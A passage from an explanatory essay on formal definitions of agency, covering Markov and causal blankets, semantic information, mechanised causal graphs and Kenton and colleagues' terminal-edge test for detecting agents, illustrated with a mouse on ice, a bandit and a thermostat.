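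The reply shows that a moving agent can have a blanket, but it makes the blanket harder to find, because there are far more functions of the physical variables than sets of them. According to Demski, Eisenstat was only partly satisfied, because a blanket that isn't built from the nodes of a causal graph doesn't automatically have causal properties. An arbitrary function of the world's state doesn't come with arrows like those in the thermostat's graph, which show that *S* is an input and *A* an output.

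### A memory that doesn't show

Another objection concerns agents that are doing nothing. Suppose a jay has buried an acorn under one of four equally likely trees and is now dozing. The jay remembers the right tree, so knowing its memory narrows four possible locations to one. The memory and the location therefore have 2 bits of mutual information, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another. But while the jay dozes, nothing it senses or does is related to the acorn.

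*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is incompatible with a Markov blanket at a single moment. The blanket equation implies that the inside can't share more information with the outside than it shares with the boundary. For the jay, those amounts are 2 and 0, so the equation doesn't hold. Minds clearly have old memories, so the definition excludes the kind of thing it should find.

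One solution is to apply the equation to whole histories, as Beck and Ramstead do. The history of the jay's senses and movements includes the afternoon when it buried the acorn, so the boundary now accounts for the memory.

Rosas and colleagues instead define a new object, the causal blanket. They divide the world into a candidate part and everything else, then relate each side's past to the other side's next state. Two histories of the outside count as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions about the part's next state, whatever the part's own history. The sensory variable records only which group of equivalent histories the outside's history belongs to. The active variable does the same for the part's history, grouping histories by what they predict about the outside's next state.

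The thermostat that switches on below 20 degrees does the same thing next whether the room is at 12 degrees or 19. Its sensory variable therefore has two values, however finely one measures the temperature. The thermostat that gives up after three cycles without warming needs a sensory variable that also records whether the room got warmer. The dozing jay is not a problem for the definition, because the definition never compares the two sides at the same moment.

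Rosas and colleagues prove that every division of a system into two parts has exactly one causal blanket, up to relabelling. The method is therefore widely applicable, but having a causal blanket is no evidence that a part is an agent, since the left half of Mr Jones's lawn also has one.

Blankets vary in how much they leave out, because the next states of the two sides may still be correlated even given both histories. If a heater switches every minute but the recording has one entry per hour, the heater and the temperature will seem to change together, with neither one's past explaining the other. Rosas and colleagues suggest using this leftover correlation to judge how poorly a division fits the picture of an agent that senses and acts. They also warn that if some variables go unrecorded, a causal blanket captures what predicts what, but not necessarily what would happen under an intervention.

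### Searching the raw data

Someone still has to choose how to divide the variables. If each variable can be internal, external, sensory or active, five variables allow 4⁵ = 1,024 assignments, and a hundred allow more than 10⁶⁰, which is too many to try. Many of these assignments would also pass the test.

Beck and Ramstead also propose choosing the boundary that gives the simplest description of the whole system. Their algorithm labels each observed element as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change over time, but an element can't switch between object and environment without first being labelled as boundary. The algorithm also fits a small number of summary variables for each label, with rules for how they change, and lets the object and the environment affect each other only through the boundary. It alternates between improving the labels and improving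 the rules. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and reported the run with the best score.

| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that pass on a swing | The swinging balls, on whichever side | Balls at the moment of collision | The balls hanging still |
| A flame burning along a fuse | The flame | Its front and back edges | Burnt and unburnt fuse |
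| The Lorenz attractor, a point that circles chaotically around two loops | The point near the left loop | The point while it crosses over | The point near the right loop |

The flame is the most impressive result because no piece of the fuse stays in it for long. Critics had used flames as a counterexample to defining things by their blankets. The fourth system was a simulation in which a disordered soup of particles forms a cell-like body. The algorithm could use up to eleven objects but used only five, which corresponded to the soup, two stages of the membrane and two of the nucleus.

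The algorithm also gave some less tidy answers. Its second most common solution for Newton's cradle labelled the still balls as the boundary, the swinging balls on one side as the object, and those on the other side as the environment, so the same motion got different labels depending on the side. For the fuse, it sometimes chose the burnt part as the object, though with a lower score. Beck and Ramstead add that this version of the algorithm, which assumes linear rules, divides systems up sensibly but can't be relied on for prediction.

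The algorithm was built to find *things*, which are at most candidates for being agents, so nothing in the table is an agent.

Unsupervised agent discovery is a cruder method that starts from the same idea. It discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest by mutual information. It then tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small leak, and if the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into sensory, active and internal ones. Its developer tried it on simple simulated controllers that each had a few internal states and shared an environment.

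The method tended to wrongly merge controllers into one agent when they interacted or drew on the same resource. It also merged controllers that behaved identically, much as a row of separate solar panels might look like a single agent because they all respond to the same sun. It often mislabelled variables that rarely changed. The merging happens because the method relies on correlation, which can come from a direct connection between two machines or from a common cause. In the solar panel example, blocking the sun from one panel would show that the others keep working.

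### What a stone lacks

Even a method that detected boundaries perfectly would pick out rocks, which aren't agents. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* makes this objection and notes that a rock's boundary usually lasts longer than a living thing's. It tentatively suggests that an agent's exchange of information with the world should fall between a lower limit, which excludes rocks, and an upper limit, which excludes noise. But that range could still include a window, which lets through a moderate amount of information and isn't an agent.

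A commenter on the post disputed the premise, arguing that a rock hit with a hammer loses its boundary, while a person hit with one is injured but still exists. On this view, the important difference is in how things keep their boundaries, and it shows only when something threatens those boundaries.

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* tries to build this into the definition. It divides the world into an interior, an active boundary, a passive boundary and an environment, and allows for leaks. Infiltration is the information that the environment provides about the next state of the interior and active boundary, beyond what their present state and the passive boundary already provide. Exfiltration is the corresponding leak outwards. The interior and boundary together must also carry out a decision-making process that maintains all these conditions.

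As worded, this excludes the stone, but it's less clear that the mathematics does. There, a decision rule is any function from the present interior and boundary to the next interior and action, and it fits if it predicts the system well over time. "Stay as you are" is such a function, and it predicts a stone extremely well. The stone would fail only if the histories under study included events that change it, such as being broken by a hammer.

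Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a test that treats the stone and the jay differently without any hammers. They ask whether a system needs the information it has about its surroundings in order to persist. To find out, they scramble that information and see what happens:

- **Rocks in fields, over a year.** Swap the rocks between fields. They crumble no faster than before.
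- **Hurricanes over the Caribbean, over an hour.** Move each one to a different stretch of warm ocean under cool air. They last about as long.
- **Birds that have stored food in a forest, over a year.** Move each bird to a random place. The birds can't find their food and are more likely to die.

Scrambling replaces the joint distribution of system and environment, p(*x*, *y*), with the product p(*x*)p(*y*), so each side keeps its own statistics but carries no information about the other. The original and scrambled versions then run forward under the same laws. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure persistence by the entropy of the system's final state, which is low if the system reliably stays within a narrow range of states and high if it could have fallen apart in many ways.

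Kolchinsky and Wolpert also work out which information matters by scrambling only part of it. In their simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle knowing exactly where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one step, so if the food is in any of the middle three places, it doesn't matter which. The agent needs to distinguish only "far left", "near" and "far right". These have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so distinguishing them takes 1.37 bits, about 60% of what the agent knows. They call this part semantic information. Scrambling all of the agent's information raises the entropy of its final state by about 22 bits.

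They tentatively define an autonomous agent as a system with a large amount of semantic information. Like the causal definition, theirs does not depend on a system's history. It also allows for misinformation. For example, a version of the simulated agent that moves away from food does better once its knowledge is scrambled.

Mr Jones is a problem for a definition based on survival. If someone scrambled everything he knows about his lawn, he would water at the wrong times but live just as long. The thermostat would also survive without information about the temperature. The modeller can replace survival with another measure of success, such as green grass, but then the modeller has supplied the goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses even the measure of survival. They also acknowledge that a system can stay low in entropy without keeping its identity, since a rhinoceros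 and a human both have low entropy.

The test also does not find the candidate agent. Baltieri (2023), in *First-principles definitions of agents*, lists "assuming we know the agent" among its limitations. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest trying different divisions of the world and different timescales, and keeping the ones with the most semantic information. They leave this for future work, and it would face the same rapid growth in the number of possible divisions.

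### Measuring traffic across the boundary

The stone also interacts little with its surroundings, which suggests measuring how much a candidate agent and its environment affect each other. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* measures this by intervening, which avoids the problem with the solar panels. Its main experiment uses a row of 210 cells, each either 0 or 1, which all update at once based on their own value and their neighbours'. Ten cells are the candidate agent and follow one rule, while the other 200 are the environment and follow another.

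The experimenter flips one cell and compares what follows with an identical run without the flip. Outward influence is the average share of later environment cells that change when the flip is inside the candidate, counting only cells the effect has had time to reach. Inward influence is the same measure with the flip in the environment and the changes counted inside the candidate. To measure retention, the experimenter flips a cell inside the candidate but resets the environment at every step to its state in the run without the flip. Any lasting difference must then have survived inside the candidate, without leaving and coming back.

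The coupling score is retention multiplied by the sum of outward and inward influence. Of 2,000 pairs of rules, 1,625 had a positive score, with influence mostly outward in 725 of them and mostly inward in 900. None of these cells had a task, so the scores measure how disturbances spread and don't identify agents.

A separate result explains why information exchange is useful. Suppose a controller receives a random challenge, 0 or 1, and has to produce a matching response through a chain of sensor, memory and action. If its error rate is below one half, every link in the chain must carry some information, and the paper derives the minimum. With a 10% error rate in the sensor, 5% in the memory and 10% in the final step, the controller succeeds 78.8% of the time. That requires at least 0.25 bits per link, and the links carry 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits. The requirement applies only to challenges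 that the controller can't predict and that no single response would satisfy, so it doesn't apply to a stone, which meets every challenge by being hard.

Reversing the controller's action, so that it does 1 whenever it should do 0, leaves every link carrying the same amount of information but lowers success to 21.2%. The paper concludes that information exchange is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of regulation.

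Neither controller adjusts its actions when their effects change, though one could argue that the reversed controller is good at a different task, which the experimenter didn't choose. If someone rewires the last step so that each action produces the opposite response, the reversed controller succeeds 78.8% of the time and the original one fails, but both keep acting as before. Someone like Mr Jones would start doing the opposite on learning of the rewiring. We can't tell from the amounts of information whether a system would adapt in this way, because they come from runs in which the wiring stays the same.

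## Giving each variable a mechanism

Ordinary causal graphs have no variables for a system's rules, so they can't show what the system would do if someone changed one of them. The solution is to give each ordinary variable a second variable that stands for its rule, and to let the rules affect one another.

### The lawn with its rules drawn in

On Mr Jones's lawn, the sprinkler *S* affects the soil *W*, which affects the grass *G*. These are object-level variables, the ordinary variables of the system. Each of them now gets a mechanism variable, written with a tilde: *S̃*, *W̃* and *G̃*. The value of a mechanism variable is a whole rule. For the grass, two numbers are enough to specify a rule:

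| Value of *G̃* | Chance of green grass in dry soil | Chance in wet soil |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grass | 0 | 1 |
| Evergreen variety | 1 | 1 |
| Variety that yellows when wet | 1 | 0 |

A patchy lawn might have the values 0 and 0.8. The soil's rule *W̃* depends on whether the hose is connected or cut. The sprinkler's rule *S̃* is Mr Jones's decision rule, which determines how his action depends on what he observes. He decides before he knows whether it will rain, so his rule is either "water" or "don't water".

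The rules now have equations of their own. With the costs and benefits used earlier, *S̃* is "water" if the grass is ordinary and the hose is connected, and otherwise "don't water". This gives the following graph:

```
 ┌─────────────────────┐
 ↓                     │
 S̃ <------- W̃          G̃
 ↓          ↓          ↓
 S -------> W -------> G
```

The graph for the timer that switches the sprinkler on every morning is the same as Mr Jones's, except that it lacks the two arrows into *S̃*. The graphs therefore differ, even though Mr Jones and the timer had the same structural causal model as long as nobody intervened on the lawn.

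The arrow from *G̃* to *S̃* points in the opposite direction to the arrows from the sprinkler to the grass. It doesn't create a cycle, because nothing in the bottom row affects the top row. It doesn't run backwards in time either, because the rule for the grass was in place before Mr Jones got up. The graph also fits Garrabrant's formula *(A → B) → A*. Together, *W̃* and *G̃* determine what watering leads to, and the arrows from them to *S̃* make the watering depend on that. Kenton and colleagues point out that this matches Garrabrant's idea that agents let the future influence the past.

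### The definition

Kenton and colleagues define a mechanised structural causal model as a structural causal model with three further properties:

- Its variables divide into object-level variables and an equal number of mechanism variables.
- Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable among its direct causes, which specifies how it depends on its object-level causes.
- The arrows between object-level variables form no cycles, but the arrows between mechanism variables may.

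The graph of such a model is a mechanised causal graph. It allows cycles among the rules because two agents' rules often depend on each other, as in the game of matching heads or tails. That game has no stable pair of fixed choices, but a rule can also give each choice a probability. If each player chooses heads half the time, neither can gain by changing their rule.

Researchers handle such cases differently. When both players choose half and half, every rule is equally good for each player, so there is no single best response. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, therefore use a relation that lists all the acceptable rules for each situation. The half-and-half pair counts as a solution because each player's rule is on that player's list. Jørgensen and colleagues use functions, which return one rule per situation, so their model has this solution only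 if each player's function happens to return "half and half" there. Their mechanism variables form a separate deterministic model, and each solution of that model produces one ordinary structural causal model for the object-level variables. Kenton and colleagues assume that there is exactly one solution under every intervention.

### Where the extra variables came from

Adding a variable for a rule began as a way to test whether the probabilities at one variable affect the answer to a particular question. The test gives that variable a "dummy" parent, whose values are the possible rules for the variable. If the dummy can influence the answer, the rule matters. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, credit this test to Geiger et al. (1990).

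Koller and Milch applied the test to games. In their main example, Alice may build a patio and wants an ocean view from it, so she considers poisoning a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard that blocks the view. Bob can't tell whether Alice has poisoned the tree, but he can see if it gets sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice needs to know Bob's rule for calling the doctor to work out whether the poison is likely to kill the tree. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, because once he sees that the tree is sick, its chance of dying is the same whatever made it sick.

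Koller and Milch say that Alice's decision to poison the tree "relies on" Bob's decision about the doctor, and they draw such relations as a separate graph. They proved that one can find the possible relations from the game graph, the causal graph that labels each variable as a decision, a utility or chance. They wanted to solve large games by splitting them into smaller ones. Their graph of relations contains only decisions, so it can't show Alice responding to a change in how trees react to poison.

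The statistician Philip Dawid extended the device to all variables in a 2002 article on influence diagrams, which are graphs with labelled decisions. In one of Dawid's diagrams, every object-level variable has a parameter variable that determines its distribution. Kenton and colleagues note that Dawid acknowledged possible links between the parameter variables but did not study them. Without those links, the diagram can represent a change to the lawn but not Mr Jones's response to it. Dawid's aim was to represent interventions. *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid's 2024 survey, still recommends adding variables that indicate interventions, and treats these indicators as non-random.

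Hammond and colleagues combined the two ideas. Their graphs have a mechanism variable for every object-level variable, as Dawid's do, and arrows into the decision rules, as in Koller and Milch's graph of relations. These arrows can come from any mechanism, including the rule for a tree or a lawn. Relations describe how each agent responds by listing its acceptable decision rules.

An arrow belongs in the finished graph only if changing one mechanism, with all the others held fixed, changes which rules are acceptable. For example, a job applicant who already knows a firm's hiring rule doesn't also need to know about the firm's profits. The profits affect the applicant only through the hiring rule, so no arrow runs directly from them to the applicant's decision rule.

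In all this work, the modeller labels the decision variables in advance. Kenton and colleagues, who built on Hammond and colleagues' work before it was published, removed these labels. Their model distinguishes only between variables and rules, so an arrow into a rule can be evidence that the variable governed by that rule is a decision.

### Interventions that nobody can adapt to

In a mechanised graph, painting the grass green is an intervention on *G*, which has no arrows to any rule, while sowing an evergreen variety is an intervention on *G̃*, which has an arrow to *S̃*.

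Hammond and colleagues call a change pre-policy if the agents know of it before they choose their rules, and post-policy if it comes after they have chosen. Their main observation is that interventions on mechanism variables represent pre-policy changes, and interventions on object-level variables represent post-policy ones. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose their rules, and need not match the order of play.

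Their example is a job market in which half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker. It sees only whether an applicant went to university. In one equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its own rule, all workers go to university and the firm hires only graduates.

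Suppose a lottery now sends a random half of the workers to university and keeps the rest out. The average cost per worker is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

- **The firm doesn't know about the lottery.** It still hires only graduates, so half the workers get jobs. The average worker ends up with 0.5 × 5 − 0.75 = 1.75.
- **The firm knows before it chooses its hiring rule.** A degree now carries no information about who is hard-working. Hiring an applicant is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 to the firm, and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so the firm hires everyone. The average worker ends up with 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

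The lottery assigns the same people to university in both cases. The difference of 2.5 comes entirely from the firm's adaptation.

An experimenter can tell a firm about a lottery but can't tell a mouse, so for animals and learning programs, Kenton and colleagues define the two kinds of intervention through repetition. A mechanism intervention changes a rule in every cycle, so the system can learn about it. An object-level intervention changes a value in only one cycle, after learning has settled, so a system that adapts only to earlier cycles can't respond in time. To measure a mechanism, the experimenter waits for learning to settle and then records many cycles. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a fully precise measurement would take infinitely many.

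### Deriving the arrow from two cycles

If a mouse can learn a changed rule only by experiencing its results, we should be able to build an arrow between rules from ordinary arrows that run forwards in time. Kenton and colleagues show how to do this using a bandit, a slot machine with several arms that may pay out at different rates.

Suppose there are two arms. The first pays 80% of the time and the second 30%. *X* is the arm the player pulls, and *U* is 1 if it pays and 0 if it doesn't. The player starts with a random arm, then pulls the same arm again if it paid and switches if it didn't.

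**Copying the variables for two cycles** gives an unrolled graph with *X*₁ → *U*₁ for the first pull and *X*₂ → *U*₂ for the second. Each of these four variables has its own mechanism. Arrows also run from *X*₁ and *U*₁ to *X̃*₂, because the first arm and its payoff determine which arm the player pulls next. Every arrow runs forwards in time or within a cycle.

**Marginalise the first cycle.** This means removing *X*₁ and *U*₁ from the graph by averaging over their possible values, while keeping any influence that passed through them. There are four possible first cycles:

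| First pull | Chance, with rates 0.8 and 0.3 | Chance, with the rates swapped | Rule for the second pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arm, pays | 0.40 | 0.15 | First arm |
| First arm, doesn't pay | 0.10 | 0.35 | Second arm |
| Second arm, pays | 0.15 | 0.40 | Second arm |
| Second arm, doesn't pay | 0.35 | 0.10 | First arm |

The chance that the player pulls the first arm in the second cycle is 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75. With the rates swapped, it is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The payoff rates in the first cycle therefore affect the player's rule in the second. Removing *U*₁ from the graph turns the path *Ũ*₁ → *U*₁ → *X̃*₂ into a direct arrow, *Ũ*₁ → *X̃*₂.

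**Merge the rules.** *X̃*₁ and *X̃*₂ become a single variable *X̃*, and *Ũ*₁ and *Ũ*₂ become *Ũ*. Intervening on a merged variable sets the rule in both cycles, while observing it means looking at the second. The result is a mechanised causal graph:

```
 X̃ <----- Ũ
 ↓        ↓
 X -----> U
```

The arrow from *Ũ* to *X̃* points the opposite way from the arrow from *X* to *U*, although it is made from arrows that all run forwards. It appears only if the player responds to payoffs. If a player starts at random and then always switches arms, they pull the first arm in the second cycle half the time, whatever the rates, so the same three steps produce no arrow from *Ũ* to *X̃*.

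Merging leaves out some information. Suppose someone swaps the arms' payout rates between the two pulls. The chance of pulling the first arm in the second cycle is still 0.75, even though that arm now pays only 30% of the time, because the effect of the *earlier* pull shaped the rule. The merged graph relies on the machine working the same way in both cycles, so that past results are a guide to present ones.

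The merged graph also leaves out how the player started. A player who always began with the first arm would have a 0.8 chance of pulling it in the second cycle, while one who always began with the second arm would have a 0.7 chance of pulling the first. This difference fades quickly. By the third cycle the chances are 0.78 and 0.77, and both approach 7/9 (about 0.778). With the rates swapped, they approach 2/9. Because the difference fades, Kenton and colleagues measure mechanisms only after learning has settled.

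### What happens to independent mechanisms

The new arrows conflict with the assumption of independent mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism does not change the others. As Kenton and colleagues state it, the assumption also means that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. Their standard example is altitude and air temperature. Countries differ in how much of their land is high, but the physical law that makes high places colder is the same everywhere.

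By their account, this principle has become the dominant guiding assumption in causal machine learning. Researchers use it to work out which way an arrow points, to learn from partly labelled data and to train programs that take actions. It also contributed to the discovery of the first exoplanet with water in its atmosphere.

The bandit example shows how the assumption can mislead. Suppose a researcher has recordings of the second pull from two casinos. The arms have payoff rates of 0.8 and 0.3 at one casino, and the rates are swapped at the other. The researcher wants to know whether the choice of arm causes the payoff or the payoff causes the choice.

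| Quantity | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the first arm | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a payoff from the first arm | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a payoff overall | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Chance that a payoff came from the first arm | 0.89 | 0.11 |

If the arm causes the payoff, the two mechanisms are the choice of arm and the payoff rate of each arm, and both differ between the casinos. If the payoff caused the choice of arm, the mechanisms would be the overall payoff rate, which would be the same in both casinos, and the way the arm depends on the payoff, which would differ. A method that relies on mechanisms changing one at a time would select the second explanation and wrongly draw the arrow from payoff to arm. This happens because the player adapted to the casino, so a single difference in the machines appears in the data as two changed mechanisms.

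Assuming independence also leads to wrong predictions. Someone who recorded play at the first casino and made this assumption would expect the player to keep pulling the first arm 75% of the time after a swap, for an expected payoff of 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.425 per pull. But players who started on the swapped machine average 0.675.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for an agent's decision rule and for any rule that matters to that decision. They therefore restrict the principle, and the methods based on it, to systems where no agents help produce the data. This would exclude much social data, as well as data from learning programs during training. They hope researchers can use their procedure for finding agents to tell where the principle is safe to use.

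For some purposes this restriction is stronger than necessary. On Mr Jones's lawn, both arrows between rules point to *S̃*, and none connects *W̃* with *G̃*. A botanist who studies only how soil affects grass can still assume that re-sowing the lawn won't change how the hose wets the soil. Problems arise when the botanist also uses records of when Mr Jones watered.

### Rules that change in the middle of a cycle

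One critic of Kenton and colleagues objected that separating rules from events assumes that rules change slowly. A person can drop a policy in response to a single event, without waiting for the next round, and other people know this and plan for it. An accurate graph would then need arrows from object-level variables to mechanism variables, which the definition doesn't include.

The critic also thought that some arrows in the mouse example, where a mouse looks for cheese on slippery ice, should point the other way. The mouse learns how the ice behaves by slipping on it, so an arrow should run from the slip to the rule. On this view, a mechanism variable stands for someone's belief about the ice, stored in a brain. The critic considered a mechanism a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and people can observe it only through the events it is supposed to govern.

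The two-cycle derivation answers much of the complaint about direction, because before marginalisation the graph contains the kind of arrow the critic wanted, from the first payoff to the rule for the second pull. The final graph omits such arrows only because it summarises the learning. The derivation also involves no beliefs. *Ũ* is the machine's actual payoff rate, which a technician could change, and the player doesn't need to estimate it. If a player does keep an estimate, the critic's arrow from payoffs to the estimate would be correct, but the estimate is a different variable from the rate.

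The derivation helps less when a rule changes within a cycle. Suppose a player who is reaching for the first arm sees a technician open the machine, and pulls the second arm instead. The modeller could shorten the cycle so that the technician's visit falls in an earlier cycle than the pull, or add the visit as an observation and give the player a larger rule, such as "pull the first arm unless someone opens the machine". Either change restores the definition for this player, but the modeller has to know beforehand which events might change the player's mind. An experimenter who doesn't know this may set a value in a single cycle and wrongly believe that no rule can adapt to it.

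The same freedom affects what counts as a rule. Another reader doubted that a physical system comes with variables and rules already separated. One of the paper's authors replied that the derivation separates them naturally, that the modeller needs to know only the object-level variables of a repeated game, and that the paper should have emphasized this more. But "repeat an arm that paid and otherwise switch" is a fixed rule if the modeller treats the previous pull as an observation, and counts as adaptive only if the modeller removes that pull from the graph.

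Removing the previous temperature from the graph does the same for the thermostat. With that variable included, the thermostat has one fixed rule, "on below 20 degrees", and nothing affects it. Without it, the rule for the current cycle is just "on" or "off". Suppose the room starts at 21 degrees. If the window is shut, the room cools to 20 and the heater stays off in the next cycle. If the window is open, the room cools to 18 and the heater comes on. The rule for the room now affects the rule for the heater, so the three steps produce an arrow, even though the thermostat would still switch on below 20 degrees if someone disconnected its heater.

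## Testing for an agent by changing mechanisms

The thermostat shows that an arrow between rules is not enough to make something an agent. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (all their decision rules) if their actions influenced the world differently. The definition starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent, and it requires the reason for an action to be something the action affects.

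To apply the definition, the experimenter first finds the arrows among all the variables and mechanisms, then tests each arrow between mechanisms to find the outcomes that an agent pursues for their own sake. From the results, the experimenter can identify which variables are decisions or utilities, and which of them belong to the same agent.

### A mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left.

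The graph is *D* → *X* → *U*, where *D* is the mouse's choice, *X* is its position afterwards, and *U* is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The rule *X̃* is set by a number *p*, the chance that the mouse ends up where it chose. The rule *Ũ* is set by *q*, the chance that the cheese is on the right. The mouse sees nothing before it chooses, so its decision rule *D̃* is either "right" or "left".

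A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its probability of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. For a mouse that goes left, the probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

| *p* (ends up where it chose) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance going left | Best choice |
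|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

In general, the chance of getting cheese by going right minus the chance by going left is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). So the mouse should go right when *p* and *q* are both above or both below one half, and left when one is above and the other below.

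A clockwork mouse that always runs right would also get the cheese 70% of the time in the conditions of the first row. If someone then moved the cheese so that *q* was 0.1, the clockwork mouse would still run right but get the cheese only 30% of the time.

### Finding the arrows

To test whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter holds every variable except those two fixed, varies the first, and checks whether the probabilities for the second change. This method, which Kenton and colleagues call leave-one-out causal discovery, works even if the arrows form loops, as arrows between rules can.

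Holding everything else fixed separates direct effects from indirect ones. If the experimenter puts the mouse on the right-hand square, its earlier choice doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese, so no arrow runs from *D* to *U*. The same method applies to the rules. With *q* held at 0.9, changing *p* from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the mouse switch from right to left, which gives an arrow from *X̃* to *D̃*. With *p* held at 0.75, changing *q* from 0.9 to 0.1 also makes it switch, which gives an arrow from *Ũ* to *D̃*. No arrows enter *X̃* or *Ũ*, because moving the cheese doesn't change the ice, and retraining the mouse changes neither the cheese's location nor the ice.

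The experimenter may have to try many settings of the other variables. If the ice had *p* = 0.5, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location, and the experimenter would find the arrow from *Ũ* to *D̃* only by changing the ice as well. Discussing the forum post in which Kenton and colleagues presented their work, one of them estimated that the running time grows as the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but the number of settings can grow much faster. With ten two-valued variables, each pair leaves eight others, which have 256 possible combinations of values.

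In the first step, the algorithm also checks the model, and it stops and reports an error if it finds an arrow from an ordinary variable to a rule, or a variable without exactly one rule. This partly answers the critic's complaint that people can drop a policy in response to a single event. The procedure would reject a model in which this happens, provided that the experimenter varied the right event.

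### What the mouse wants for its own sake

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but its position matters to it only as a way to get the cheese. To detect this difference, the experimenter needs a way to cut a variable off from its effects. Kenton and colleagues do this by changing the rule of each variable it directly affects, so that the affected variable *V* no longer depends on its ordinary causes:

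Pr(*V* | causes of *V*, do(*Ṽ* = *ṽ*)) = Pr(*V* | do(*Ṽ* = *ṽ*)).

Here do(*Ṽ* = *ṽ*) means a structural mechanism intervention, which sets the rule for *V* to *ṽ*. For example, the experimenter could carry the mouse to a random square whatever it chose, so that its choice no longer affects its position. Or the experimenter could toss a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, so that its position no longer affects whether it gets any. These have to be changes to rules, so that the mouse has a chance to learn about them. A mouse that didn't know about the coin would keep responding to the ice, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it cared about its position.

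An arrow from *W̃* to *Ṽ* is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. *Ṽ* still responds to *W̃* under at least one set of structural interventions that cuts *W* off from everything it directly affects.
2. *Ṽ* does not respond to *W̃* under any set of structural interventions that cuts *V* off from everything it directly affects.

For the arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule, the first condition means that the cheese must not depend on the mouse's position. If a coin flip decides whether the mouse gets cheese, its chance is 0.5 whether it goes left or right, and whether *p* is 0.75 or 0.25. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, so this arrow is not terminal. Without the first condition, the procedure would list the mouse's position as one of the mouse's goals.

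The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule meets the first condition automatically, because *U* affects nothing else in the graph and there is nothing to cut. For the second condition, the experimenter cuts choice off from position. Suppose someone always carries the mouse to the right-hand square. Its chance of cheese is then 0.9 whichever way it chose, and if *q* falls to 0.1, its chance is 0.1 whichever way it chose. The mouse is much worse off, but a different choice would not help, so its rule stays the same. The arrow is terminal:

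```
 ┌─────── terminal ───────┐
 ↓                        │
 D̃ <--------- X̃           Ũ
 ↓            ↓           ↓
 D ---------> X --------> U
```

The thermostat shows why the second condition is necessary. In the room that starts at 21 degrees, its rule depends on how far the room cools in the first cycle, when the heater is off. The rule responds to the room the same way even if someone disconnects the heater, so the arrow fails the second condition. Under the first condition alone, the thermostat would count as an agent with the temperature as its goal.

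Koons's ice in a rock crevice, which seemed to satisfy the one-sentence definition, fails for a similar reason. If steel bars held the crevice open or clamps held it shut, whatever the ice did, there would still be more ice in an open crevice than in a closed one. The amount of ice responds to the crevice whether or not the ice has any effect on it, so the ice isn't there *in order to* keep the crevice open. The causal test doesn't need Koons's requirement that a thing's functions support one another.

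The second condition is easy to omit or misstate. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a short account for general readers, mentions only the first. The full paper's formal definition of the second condition is correct, but its informal description states the test backwards, as Roman Leventov pointed out in the comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues.

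*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) instead uses cuts to measure how robustly an agent's decision rule depends on a given mechanism. The measure is the size of the smallest set of object-level interventions that would leave the agent with no incentive to let its decision rule depend on that mechanism.

An experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) has much the same logic as the first condition. A language model had to cross a grid where a locked door blocked the way to its goal. It always collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal. In other trials the key was useless, so an agent that treated keys purely as a means would have ignored it. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

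If the model's route depended on where the useless key was, applying the labels strictly would make the key one of its objectives. The paper describes the key as a distractor, which seems closer to the truth, but a terminal edge is either present or absent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects more generally that the test only sorts systems into agents and non-agents, although the view of agency that inspired it allows for degrees. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt helped write both this paper and the 2022 one.

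### Reading off the agents

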